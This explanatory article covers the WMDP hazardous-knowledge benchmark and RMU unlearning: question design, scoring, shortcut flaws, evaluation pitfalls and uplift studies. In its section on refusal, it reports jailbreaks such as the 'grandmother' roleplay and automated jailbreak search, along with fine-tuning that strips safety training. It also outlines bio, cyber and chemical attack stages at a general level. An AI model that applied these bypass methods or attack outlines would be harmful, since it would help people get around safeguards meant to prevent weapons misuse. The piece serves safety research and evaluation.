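# The WMDP benchmark and RMU unlearning: measuring and removing hazardous knowledge in language models

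## Why dangerous knowledge in language models became a research target

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers use it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a language model has, meaning knowledge that would materially help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the benchmark in March 2024 with academic and industry partners. In the accompanying paper, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues also presented a method for removing such knowledge from a model, now called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

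The questions also measure how well the method works. If it succeeds, a model's WMDP score should fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 57 subjects, should fall only slightly.

### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model processes text in small pieces, called tokens, and uses a stack of layers to predict the next one. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, transforms it and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The activations are the vectors that the layers compute for a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

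Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors in predicting that text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Apart from some filtering of the text, nobody chooses which facts the model learns. Predicting virology papers well requires some knowledge of virology, so a model trained on enough of them acquires that knowledge.

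Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. It changes the weights in the same way as the original training, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, but anyone else who can train the model can fine-tune it for their own purposes.

A language model's knowledge of a subject such as smallpox is stored in weights that also serve other subjects, so there is no separate entry that an engineer could find and delete. Researchers also still have a poor understanding of how these models work internally.

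### Refusal leaves the knowledge in place

The main safeguard against misuse is a kind of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on harmful requests and reward it for declining them, often using ratings from human annotators. This changes the model's responses but does not require removing the underlying facts from its weights, and there are two good reasons to think they remain there.

One way to get past a model's refusal is a prompt called a jailbreak. In early jailbreaks, which TIME described in March 2024, ChatGPT users asked the system to play their dead grandmother, who had been a chemical engineer at a napalm factory. Developers tend to fix such weaknesses as they find them, but in July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published a way to generate jailbreaks by automated search. Li and colleagues ran this kind of search against Yi-34B, an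 open chat model that had refused two hazardous questions when asked directly, and soon got it to start answering both. Newer models resist most of the older jailbreaks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Fine-tuning gives the stronger evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken it. A handful of examples is far too few to teach a model virology, so if the model then gives detailed answers, it must already have had the knowledge.

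### From deleting records to deleting a field

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, contrasted unlearning with refusal: existing safeguards teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning removes it "from the model altogether". People immediately questioned whether RMU does this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told TIME that testing a model's answers is easy but may not reveal whether the information is gone.

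Unlearning predates the worry about weapons, and interest in it grew because of privacy law. Under the "right to be forgotten", a person can ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still retain traces of it. The most reliable remedy has been to discard the model and train a new one without the data, which can cost millions of dollars, according to *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*, from the University of Maryland's TRAILS institute. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed machine unlearning as a cheaper alternative in 2015, and most later methods erased particular samples or facts.

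Deleting records is at least a well-defined problem, because the company knows which records to remove and can use a model trained without them as the standard for success. In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft tried to erase the Harry Potter books from a model, which is harder because traces of a famous story appear all over the internet. But it is still fairly clear what belongs to a fictional world, and little else a model knows depends on it.

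Dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from the rest of a scientific field. Knowledge of how viruses spread is useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers, and people who repair software need to know how it fails. Li and colleagues attempted removal only for biology and cybersecurity. TIME reported that they left out chemistry because they judged that dangerous chemistry was much more closely tied to general chemistry and could enable less damage.

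Removing hazardous knowledge also poses a difficulty that privacy cases do not. Someone who wanted to delete every dangerous fact would first have to collect them all, and the collection could leak. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter item *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* gives this as the reason the method targets whole topics and works without the hazardous information itself.

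Unlearning a field therefore has to work from samples. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse on a forget set, which holds texts with knowledge it should lose, and stays the same on a retain set, which holds texts with knowledge it should keep. Li and colleagues built their forget sets from PubMed research papers for biology and from GitHub passages for cybersecurity, and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Researchers hope the damage spreads to the rest of the dangerous field, including facts that appear in none of the samples.

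Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of the unlearning data because a method trained on them could lower the score without removing any other hazardous knowledge. The separation is not perfect, since the biology forget set includes papers that the experts used to write the questions.

### Who holds the weights

How robust unlearning has to be depends on what an attacker can do with the model, which differs greatly between closed and open-weight models.

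A closed model runs on the provider's computers. Users reach it through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other software send prompts and receive answers), and they never see the weights. The provider can filter prompts and answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Attackers can only send prompts, so the main threat is jailbreaking. Unlearning is supposed to prevent even a jailbroken model from giving dangerous answers, by removing the knowledge it would need.

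Some providers of closed models let customers fine-tune a private copy through the API. Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's safety training, even though the weights never leave the company. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety proposed applying unlearning after the customer fine-tunes the copy and before the provider deploys it, so that nobody outside the company can train the model after unlearning. The approach makes sense, though the provider would have to repeat the procedure for every customer's copy.

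Li and colleagues also proposed a way to preserve legitimate users' access to this knowledge. The provider would serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for vetted users such as virologists and security professionals. This works only if the provider can check who its customers are and what they intend, which they acknowledge is a challenge.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The provider cannot see how people use the model or recall it, and users can switch off any filter that comes with it. An attacker can fine-tune it on any data for as long as they like, and can also inspect or edit its activations. Training the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They caution, however, that one capable team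 can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

Li and colleagues built their method for closed models. They found that fine-tuning a model after unlearning restored the lost performance, and the Center for AI Safety told its newsletter readers that the technique "does not mitigate risks from open-source models". The paper does claim a smaller benefit for open models, which is that nobody can misuse them as released.

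Hazardous knowledge can be removed from a model's weights or only suppressed, meaning that the weights still carry it but the model fails to use it. Suppression may be good enough for a closed model if no prompt can reverse it. The difference matters for an open-weight model because attackers can work on the weights for as long as they like to try to recover any knowledge that remains.

### Who built WMDP, and why then

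In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed officials to understand and reduce the risk of AI helping people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also addressed cyberattacks. It gave researchers a reason to hurry, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, had to help write standards for powerful "dual-use" models and would need ways to measure them.

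The project team's funding request on the grants platform Manifund, *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*, included a promise to pass the results to NIST. Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, backed the grant, saying that research now had a much better chance of shaping regulation. He disclosed that he would be advising the project. The team asked for $280,000 to pay consultants and contractors and got $190,000, because that was all the platform had left. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber knowledge, but the benchmark left out the radiological and nuclear parts.

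The other motive was the lack of a public test for dangerous knowledge. AI companies and governments had begun to test models for dangerous abilities, but mostly in private, by hand, and for a few specific routes to harm. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, and a good result on one route is little evidence of safety on the others. Researchers also could not check whether their ideas for making models safer worked. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told TIME that there had been no benchmark for discussing "how dangerous one model is versus another."

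Readers might learn dangerous information from a public test of weapons knowledge. The two lead organisations paid experts about $200,000, and according to Anjali Gopal of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a lot of the experts' work went into finding questions that could test for dangerous knowledge and still be safe to publish. They settled on proxy questions, which are harmless themselves but which people who know closely related hazardous material can usually answer. Gopal and her SecureBio colleagues worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California, Berkeley, and more than a dozen other institutions. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed the unlearning method.

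### Two versions of the benchmark

The first release, on 5 March 2024, had 4,157 questions and an unlearning method named CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The project's change log, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists a fix on 8 March to how answer options were shuffled in the cybersecurity questions.

A larger revision followed on 23 April. The team fixed formatting errors and dropped cybersecurity questions that were too long to run conveniently. It also dropped biology questions with too little potential for misuse, and thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for pointing these out. The revision also replaced CUT with RMU, a simpler method that performs about as well.

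| | First release (March 2024) | Revised version (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Unlearning method | CUT | RMU |

The revision removed 489 questions, nearly 12% of the original set, about half of them from biology. The version published later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning has the 3,668 questions that people normally mean by WMDP.

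The difference matters when comparing scores. In March TIME reported Yi-34B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions as 46%, but the revised paper reports 49.7% for the same model before unlearning. That gap is small compared with the effect of unlearning, which lowered the model's accuracy to 29% in both versions, but it is larger than many of the differences between models. The revised paper also keeps some results from the first release, including the experiment in which Li and colleagues used the original questions and method and found that fine-tuning brought back the lost knowledge.

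## How the WMDP questions stand in for dangerous knowledge

To find proxy questions, Li and colleagues had to decide which knowledge was safe to ask about and how it should relate to the dangerous knowledge.

### Three levels of hazard

In the launch announcement, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, coloured green, yellow and red. Green knowledge is ordinary science and computing that a model should keep, such as how to grow yeast. Red knowledge would directly help an attacker. Yellow knowledge is close to red in subject matter, but experts judged it safe to publish. All the WMDP questions come from the yellow level.

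Researchers draw two inferences from WMDP scores. When they test a model, they take a high score on yellow questions as a sign that it probably has red knowledge as well. This only requires that models tend to learn both kinds together, which is plausible because both appear in the same scientific literature. When they evaluate unlearning, they take a drop in the yellow score as a sign that the red knowledge is gone too. This is a stronger assumption, because a method could damage the yellow knowledge and leave the red knowledge intact. Li and colleagues checked both inferences on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish, and the results were encouraging.

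### Precursors, neighbours and components

A yellow question can relate to red knowledge in three ways.

A precursor is something a person would normally learn before the hazardous knowledge. The paper's example is research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which scientists have made more dangerous in order to study them. Someone trying to develop a new virus as a weapon would build on this research, so a model without knowledge of it probably lacks much of the hazardous knowledge that depends on it.

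Neighbouring knowledge is on the same topic as the hazardous knowledge but falls just short of being hazardous. For example, questions about obtaining or making chemicals range from harmless to highly sensitive. Li and colleagues asked questions just on the safe side of the boundary.

A component is one part of a weapon or an attack. A cyberweapon needs a way into the target, a trigger and a payload (the code that does the damage), and a question can cover one of these without including how to combine them. Many components have legitimate uses, so Li and colleagues preferred those used mainly in attacks.

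Questions about precursors and components support stronger conclusions than questions about neighbours. An attacker needs the precursors and components, so a model that lacks them is unlikely to be much help. Neighbours are harmless facts that an attacker doesn't need. They are informative only because a model that knows them usually knows the related hazardous facts too, and a model could in principle know a hazardous fact without knowing its neighbour.

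Sorting knowledge by level also has a weakness. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* points out that models may combine seemingly harmless pieces of information for harmful purposes. If so, experts who grade one fact at a time will miss the part of the danger that comes from combining facts.

### From threat models to questions

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*, the experts wrote threat models before they wrote questions. A threat model describes how an attacker would proceed and where a language model's knowledge could help, and each subject has its own.

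The biology threat model covers an attack from the idea to the release of a pathogen. The attacker plans the attack, chooses or designs an agent, gathers what is needed to build it, and tests it. If the results are poor, the attacker can revise the design and try again before release.

Facts may not be what holds such an attacker back, because someone with the right knowledge still needs equipment and supplies. Li and colleagues accept that these could be the true bottleneck, but they give three reasons to test for knowledge anyway:

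- Laboratory automation, outsourcing and the growth of amateur biology may make equipment and supplies easier to get.
- Some knowledge helps an attacker get past the controls on supplies.
- Even if the other obstacles remain, an attacker who knows about more dangerous agents can be expected to do more damage.

These are good reasons to measure knowledge, though they leave open how much risk a given amount of it adds.

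The cybersecurity threat model has four stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker collects information about the target. During weaponisation, they find a weakness and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. During exploitation, they launch the exploit to deliver a payload, which might install hidden software or crash the system. During post-exploitation, they mostly try to keep control of the machine without alerting anyone. Li and colleagues put particular effort into questions about weaponisation. This stage normally takes a lot of skill, so a model that could do it would let much less skilled people carry out powerful attacks.

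In the chemistry threat model, the attacker obtains the starting materials, makes the weapon or explosive, purifies and checks the product, transports it in secret and finally deploys it. The attacker must hide every step from police and regulators, and so cannot rely on large chemical suppliers or, for the most part, on regulated laboratories. This makes the chemistry harder. Li and colleagues wrote questions about both the chemistry and this kind of evasion.

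### What the 3,668 questions cover

More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity.

| Subject | Questions | Share of total | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | Bioweapons and bioterrorism; dual-use virology; enhanced potential pandemic pathogens; viral vectors; reverse genetics; wider access to dangerous agents |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | The four stages of an attack; review of assembly code (low-level instructions for a processor) |
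| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | General knowledge; procurement; synthesis; purification; analysis; deployment; avoiding detection |

A single average over all the questions would therefore mostly reflect cybersecurity and hardly reflect chemistry, so researchers usually report separate scores by subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports separate scores for biology and cybersecurity and leaves out chemistry, as Li and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments.

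The number of questions in each set also limits the precision of its score. If the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points in cybersecurity, 1.4 in biology and 2.5 in chemistry. Two models whose chemistry scores differ by three points may therefore have equal knowledge of the subject.

The questions are less independent than this calculation assumes, because some cover the same facts. Others test skill more than knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes experiments on a filtered version of WMDP that leaves out both kinds.

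### Writing and checking the questions

The experts received more than $200,000 in fees, or roughly $50 for each of the 4,157 questions in the first release. That is a modest price for specialist work, since it also paid for checking. The Center for AI Safety said that at least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The team also asked experts to flag any question they thought contained sensitive information, based on their own views of the risks, and immediately dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional experts checked each question in these subjects for sensitive information. Cybersecurity questions did not get this extra check.

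This process leans towards caution, since a single objection was enough to exclude a question. As a result, the reviewers removed the questions closest to real hazards, which would presumably have been the best indicators of hazardous knowledge. The process was less effective at catching questions that were too harmless, and the team found some of those in the biology set only after the first release.

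Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publishing the dataset complied with two sets of US export rules. US law can treat sharing technical information with foreigners as an export. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military goods and related technical data. The Export Administration Regulations cover a broader range of goods and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses.

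### How a model takes the test

The model receives a line naming the subject, one question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer". Li and colleagues test it zero-shot, meaning the prompt includes no solved examples.

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next in a text. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability. The testing software compares only the logits for A, B, C and D and takes the letter with the highest one as the model's answer. WMDP accuracy is the percentage of questions for which this letter is correct. A correct answer gets the same credit whether its logit is slightly higher than the other three or much higher.

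The software reads the answer from the logits, so the model never writes a reply and cannot refuse. A chat model that declines every question about weapons in conversation may still get a high WMDP score. This is useful in a test of knowledge, since refusal training can leave the knowledge in place. But the model also cannot write out its reasoning before it answers, so the score may understate what it could work out step by step.

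Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score, so Li and colleagues used a public program, lm-evaluation-harness, to give every model the questions in the same format. They tested general knowledge with MMLU in the same way. Inspect Evals, an open collection of model tests on a UK government site, also includes *WMDP*, with the revised set of 3,668 questions.

### Correcting for guessing

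Random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, so raw scores are easy to misread. A standard correction for multiple-choice tests estimates how many of a model's correct answers did not come from guessing.

Suppose that a model knows the answers to k percent of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. It gets all of the k percent right, plus a quarter of the remaining 100 − k percent:

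accuracy = k + (100 − k) / 4

Solving for k, as a fraction of all the questions, gives

share known = (accuracy − 25) / 75

Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model that Li and colleagues used in their experiments, scored 63.7% on the revised biology questions. Subtracting the 25 points expected from chance and dividing by 75 gives 0.516, so the model could answer about 52% of the questions, or about 657 of 1,273, without guessing. Random guesses on the other 616 would add about 154 correct answers, for a total of 811, or 63.7%.

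Correcting for guessing changes low scores the most. If unlearning lowers a raw score from 60% to 30%, the estimated share of questions the model knows the answer to drops from 47% to 7%.

The formula is only approximate because knowledge is usually partial. A model that can rule out two options and then guesses will get half of such questions right, and the formula counts this as knowledge of a third of them. A model that has learned something false may do worse than chance, which lowers the estimate. Some models also choose one letter more often than the others, and could score well above 25% without any relevant knowledge if the correct answers were concentrated on that letter. The team therefore had to fix the faulty shuffling in the first release of the cybersecurity questions.

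Scores close to 25% also need allowance for luck. About 95% of the time, a model that guesses every answer will score between about 21% and 29% on the chemistry questions, and between about 23% and 27% on the cybersecurity questions.

### Where models stood in 2024

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to get an upper bound for the open-weight models in their experiments. On the revised questions, it scored 82.2% in biology, 55.3% in cybersecurity and 64.7% in chemistry. The table lists these scores beside those from the first release, each followed by the corrected share known.

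| Model and version of WMDP | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, first release | 65.5% (54% known) | 42.9% (24%) | 44.2% (26%) |
| Yi-34B, first release | 76.3% (68% known) | 45.8% (28%) | 54.4% (39%) |
| GPT-4, first release | 81.6% (75% known) | 51.8% (36%) | 59.7% (46%) |
| GPT-4, revised version | 82.2% (76% known) | 55.3% (40%) | 64.7% (53%) |

Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores are now mainly useful as a baseline. In each subject, the models ranked in the same order as on MMLU, which measures general ability, as expected if models pick up this knowledge along with everything else in their training data.

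All three models scored highest in biology and lowest in cybersecurity, but the cybersecurity questions may just be harder. Different experts wrote the questions for each subject, and nobody set them to a common level of difficulty, so the scores don't show that the models were more dangerous in biology.

GPT-4's chemistry scores show how much the details of testing can matter. Its score rose by 5 points after the revision, which removed only four of the 412 chemistry questions. Even if GPT-4 had answered all four incorrectly, removing them would have raised its score by only about 0.6 points. Most of the increase must have another cause, such as the corrected formatting or a change in how Li and colleagues ran the test.

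### Could the questions guide an attacker?

A collection of questions might help an attacker even if each question is harmless on its own. Weapons experts chose the topics, so someone planning an attack could use the benchmark as a list of what to study. Anjali Gopal, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the questions, told TIME that careless disclosure in biosecurity can show people exactly where to look for the biggest threats.

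Li and colleagues raise the objection themselves in an appendix on how their work could affect catastrophic risks. They say that WMDP "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use" and so make a catastrophe easier to cause. They answer that the review process removed sensitive questions before publication.

I don't think the review fully answers the objection, because reviewers judged the questions one at a time and the objection is about the whole collection. The lawyers did consider the benchmark as a whole, but a dataset can comply with export rules and still be a useful guide to what to study.

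A better defence is that the outlines of these threat models were already public. The paper cites earlier descriptions of the stages of a cyberattack by the defence company Lockheed Martin (2011) and the nonprofit MITRE (2020), and a 2023 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on how AI could assist the development of biological weapons. The experts also drew on published papers for the biology questions. Anyone able to use the benchmark could probably find this material without it.

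The benchmark adds the experts' selection, which could save an attacker some time. The April 2024 revision slightly increased this risk because it removed biology questions with little potential for misuse, leaving a set more relevant to weapons. The same change made WMDP a better test. Any public benchmark of this kind involves that trade-off, since the topics that best test a model's hazardous knowledge are also the ones that would interest an attacker.

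In 2024 people could freely download the questions but had to fill in a form to request the biology papers the team had collected for unlearning, according to a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms. A later copy there lists the papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data.

The questions probably add little risk, but this conclusion rests on expert judgment. Li and colleagues report no experiment on whether reading the questions helps a novice plan an attack. Sharing them only with vetted researchers would have reduced the risk further, but it would also have kept most outsiders from repeating the tests, one of the main problems WMDP was meant to solve.

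## What a WMDP score can and cannot show

Li and colleagues think a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. But a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They suggest treating a high score as a warning, so a model above some threshold could go to biosecurity experts for closer testing.

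Under that arrangement, a false alarm costs some extra testing. A false reassurance is worse, because nobody looks any further at a model that passes. The inference from a low score therefore matters most, and it depends on four premises:

- Models that do badly on the public questions also lack the more hazardous knowledge close to them.
- The questions measure knowledge and not skill at taking tests.
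- A model that gets the answers wrong no longer has the knowledge.
- Knowledge is what attackers are short of.

### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. To check whether the public questions track hazardous knowledge, they tested Zephyr-7B on the withheld questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Each version scored about the same on these as on the public biology set, where unlearning lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%.

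The test on withheld questions is some evidence that unlearning damages dangerous knowledge as well as publishable knowledge. But Li and colleagues claim more than this when they cite the test as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. The test only compared two versions of one small model, Zephyr-7B, on more multiple-choice questions. They also unlearned two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but don't report the withheld test for either. They had no withheld set for cybersecurity or chemistry.

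The sample is also small, at 122 questions. A score near 31% therefore has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the unlearned model's true accuracy on such questions could be as high as 39%. That would mean it could still answer 19% of them without guessing.

A bigger problem is that the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, have the same format, and differ in almost nothing except sensitivity. If unlearning made the model bad at virology in general, its scores on both sets would fall, whether or not it had lost the hazardous facts. RMU did cause this kind of damage, since Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions also fell to about chance. The withheld test shows that the damage spread beyond the public questions, but it can't show whether the knowledge was gone.

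The questions may also become a weaker indicator of danger over time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of questions can't keep up with new threats and technologies.

### Right answers without the question

Multiple-choice questions sometimes give away their answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet a model that followed it would appear to know 28% of the answers after the correction for guessing.

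They then showed three open-weight models the four options for each question but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 did best even though its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP was released, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain the result.

All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the biology set. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models were probably responding to the same features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. The table shows the results for three models they trained themselves, one on ordinary text and two on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats.

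| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the stricter test, the unfiltered model's estimated share of known answers drops from 37% to 24%. Test-taking tricks don't explain the whole drop. Filtering out biology texts lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the rest. If models answered the shortcut questions purely from features such as length, filtering should have had little effect. Some options are probably complete statements about biology, so a model that knows the subject can pick out the true one without seeing the question. The stricter test therefore discards some questions that do measure knowledge.

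O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models without showing them the options. The software calculates the probability the model gives each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The other 197 make sense only when the options are visible, for instance because one option is "all of the above". The filtered models scored 34% to 35% on the stricter multiple-choice test but about chance on this version, so some of their multiple-choice score probably came from comparing the options.

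Li and colleagues also worry that models may have memorised some of the answers, since many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. A model that has memorised a fact from a paper may do as well on the question as one that understands the biology, but it would presumably be less use to someone whose experiment had gone wrong. Li and colleagues suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training data ends.

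### What an unlearned model should score

Li and colleagues aim for a score near 25% after unlearning, but a model that had lost only its hazardous knowledge should score higher.

One reason is that some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, went through 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 of them tested no dangerous knowledge. Some of these were about everyday tasks such as managing files. Unlearning should leave this knowledge alone, so Easley and Farquhar worked out what a perfectly unlearned model would score. Their example was Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google that got 58% of the cybersecurity questions right before unlearning. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, its score would be

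(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

The harmless questions tend to be basic, so the model would probably get more than 58% of them right. If it got all 20 right, its overall score would be 37%. Easley and Farquhar therefore treat scores between 30% and 37% as roughly ideal.

The count is so small that sampling error alone could put the true share of harmless questions anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Easley and Farquhar also had a stake in the result, because their own unlearning method left Gemma 2 9B at 37%, which is within their range but would look mediocre against a target of 25%. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute, because a model that keeps harmless knowledge should be able to answer harmless questions.

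The ideal score on the biology questions may be higher still. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had little chance to learn the material, scored 40% to 41% on the full set. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 31.2%, which is also well below the 46% from choosing the longest option. The comparison with the filtered models is rough, since these are different models and the filters may have missed some documents. But a model that had never learned the facts could still have used clues in the wording, so a score as low as 31% suggests that RMU also disrupted the model's ability to handle biology questions at all.

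### Low scores without lost knowledge

A model may also score badly on WMDP while still being able to answer many of the questions. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found an example in a version of Llama 3 8B. The model had supposedly unlearned knowledge related to biological weapons through Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

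The model scored about 25% on biology in the standard WMDP test, which compares the logits for the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues then asked the same questions in Llama 3's conversation format. The model now mostly wrote free text that did not necessarily start with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and human readers identify the option each reply chose. Accuracy was above 45% whether GPT-4o or the human readers judged the replies.

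The weights were the same in both tests, so the standard procedure had underestimated what the model could do. Qi and colleagues conclude that it still had much of the knowledge. Later work on shortcuts makes this result less decisive, because always choosing the longest option also scores about 45%, and some of the increase may have come from clues in the wording. Qi and colleagues' stronger evidence is that fine-tuning a later version of the model on text unrelated to biological weapons also brought back most of its score.

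TAR's developers released that later version after finding that biology texts had contaminated the retain set. Its score did not jump when Qi and colleagues changed the format, but the model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. A low score from such a model may mostly reflect a general failure on biology.

Easley and Farquhar give the simpler example of a model trained to always answer A, which would also score about 25% if the correct letters were evenly spread. They consider low multiple-choice accuracy necessary but not sufficient for unlearning, so they also measured cross-entropy on written answers, which rises as the model assigns the correct text a lower probability.

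The two measures can disagree sharply. On the cybersecurity material, RMU lowered Gemma 2 9B's multiple-choice accuracy by 24 points but raised cross-entropy by only 1.7. Gradient difference, a method that directly trains a model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, raised cross-entropy by 35.5 but lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. After gradient difference, the model was extremely unlikely to write the correct answers but could still recognise them almost as well as before. Someone who looked only at WMDP accuracy would conclude that RMU had worked and gradient difference had failed, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the written answers.

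A low score is better evidence that an ordinary model lacks knowledge than that an unlearned one does. When nobody has tried to lower a model's score, a low score most likely means that the model doesn't know the answers. With an unlearned model, researchers also have to rule out trouble with the multiple-choice format, general damage to the model's knowledge of the subject, and knowledge that the model has but fails to use. This is a problem because judging unlearning methods is one of WMDP's two main purposes.

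Even when a model truly lacks hazardous knowledge, the protection is limited. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool might therefore help an attacker more than its WMDP score suggests, although the attacker could also search without the model.

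### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

Someone trying to make a biological weapon may be held back more by a lack of materials, equipment or laboratory skill than by a lack of facts. Li and colleagues give reasons for testing knowledge anyway, and they point out that some questions cover practical knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment. Their reasons don't show that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle today.

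*The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* says that its questions about building a pathogen mostly cover information a low-skilled person could readily find online. If so, a model that answers them correctly may mainly save an attacker time.

Uplift studies offer more direct evidence because they compare people working with and without AI. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguished "real uplift", which helps people carry out laboratory work, from uplift in knowledge alone. Participants with no laboratory experience attempted a complex biological procedure, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with only the internet. The study was too small to produce statistically significant results.

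Two larger studies followed in February 2026, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied work done entirely on a computer. Their team came mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, which had both helped create WMDP. The researchers gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI also outscored experts who had the internet but no AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

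In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and had to work out which materials they needed.

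Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results across tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and more than a doubling. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

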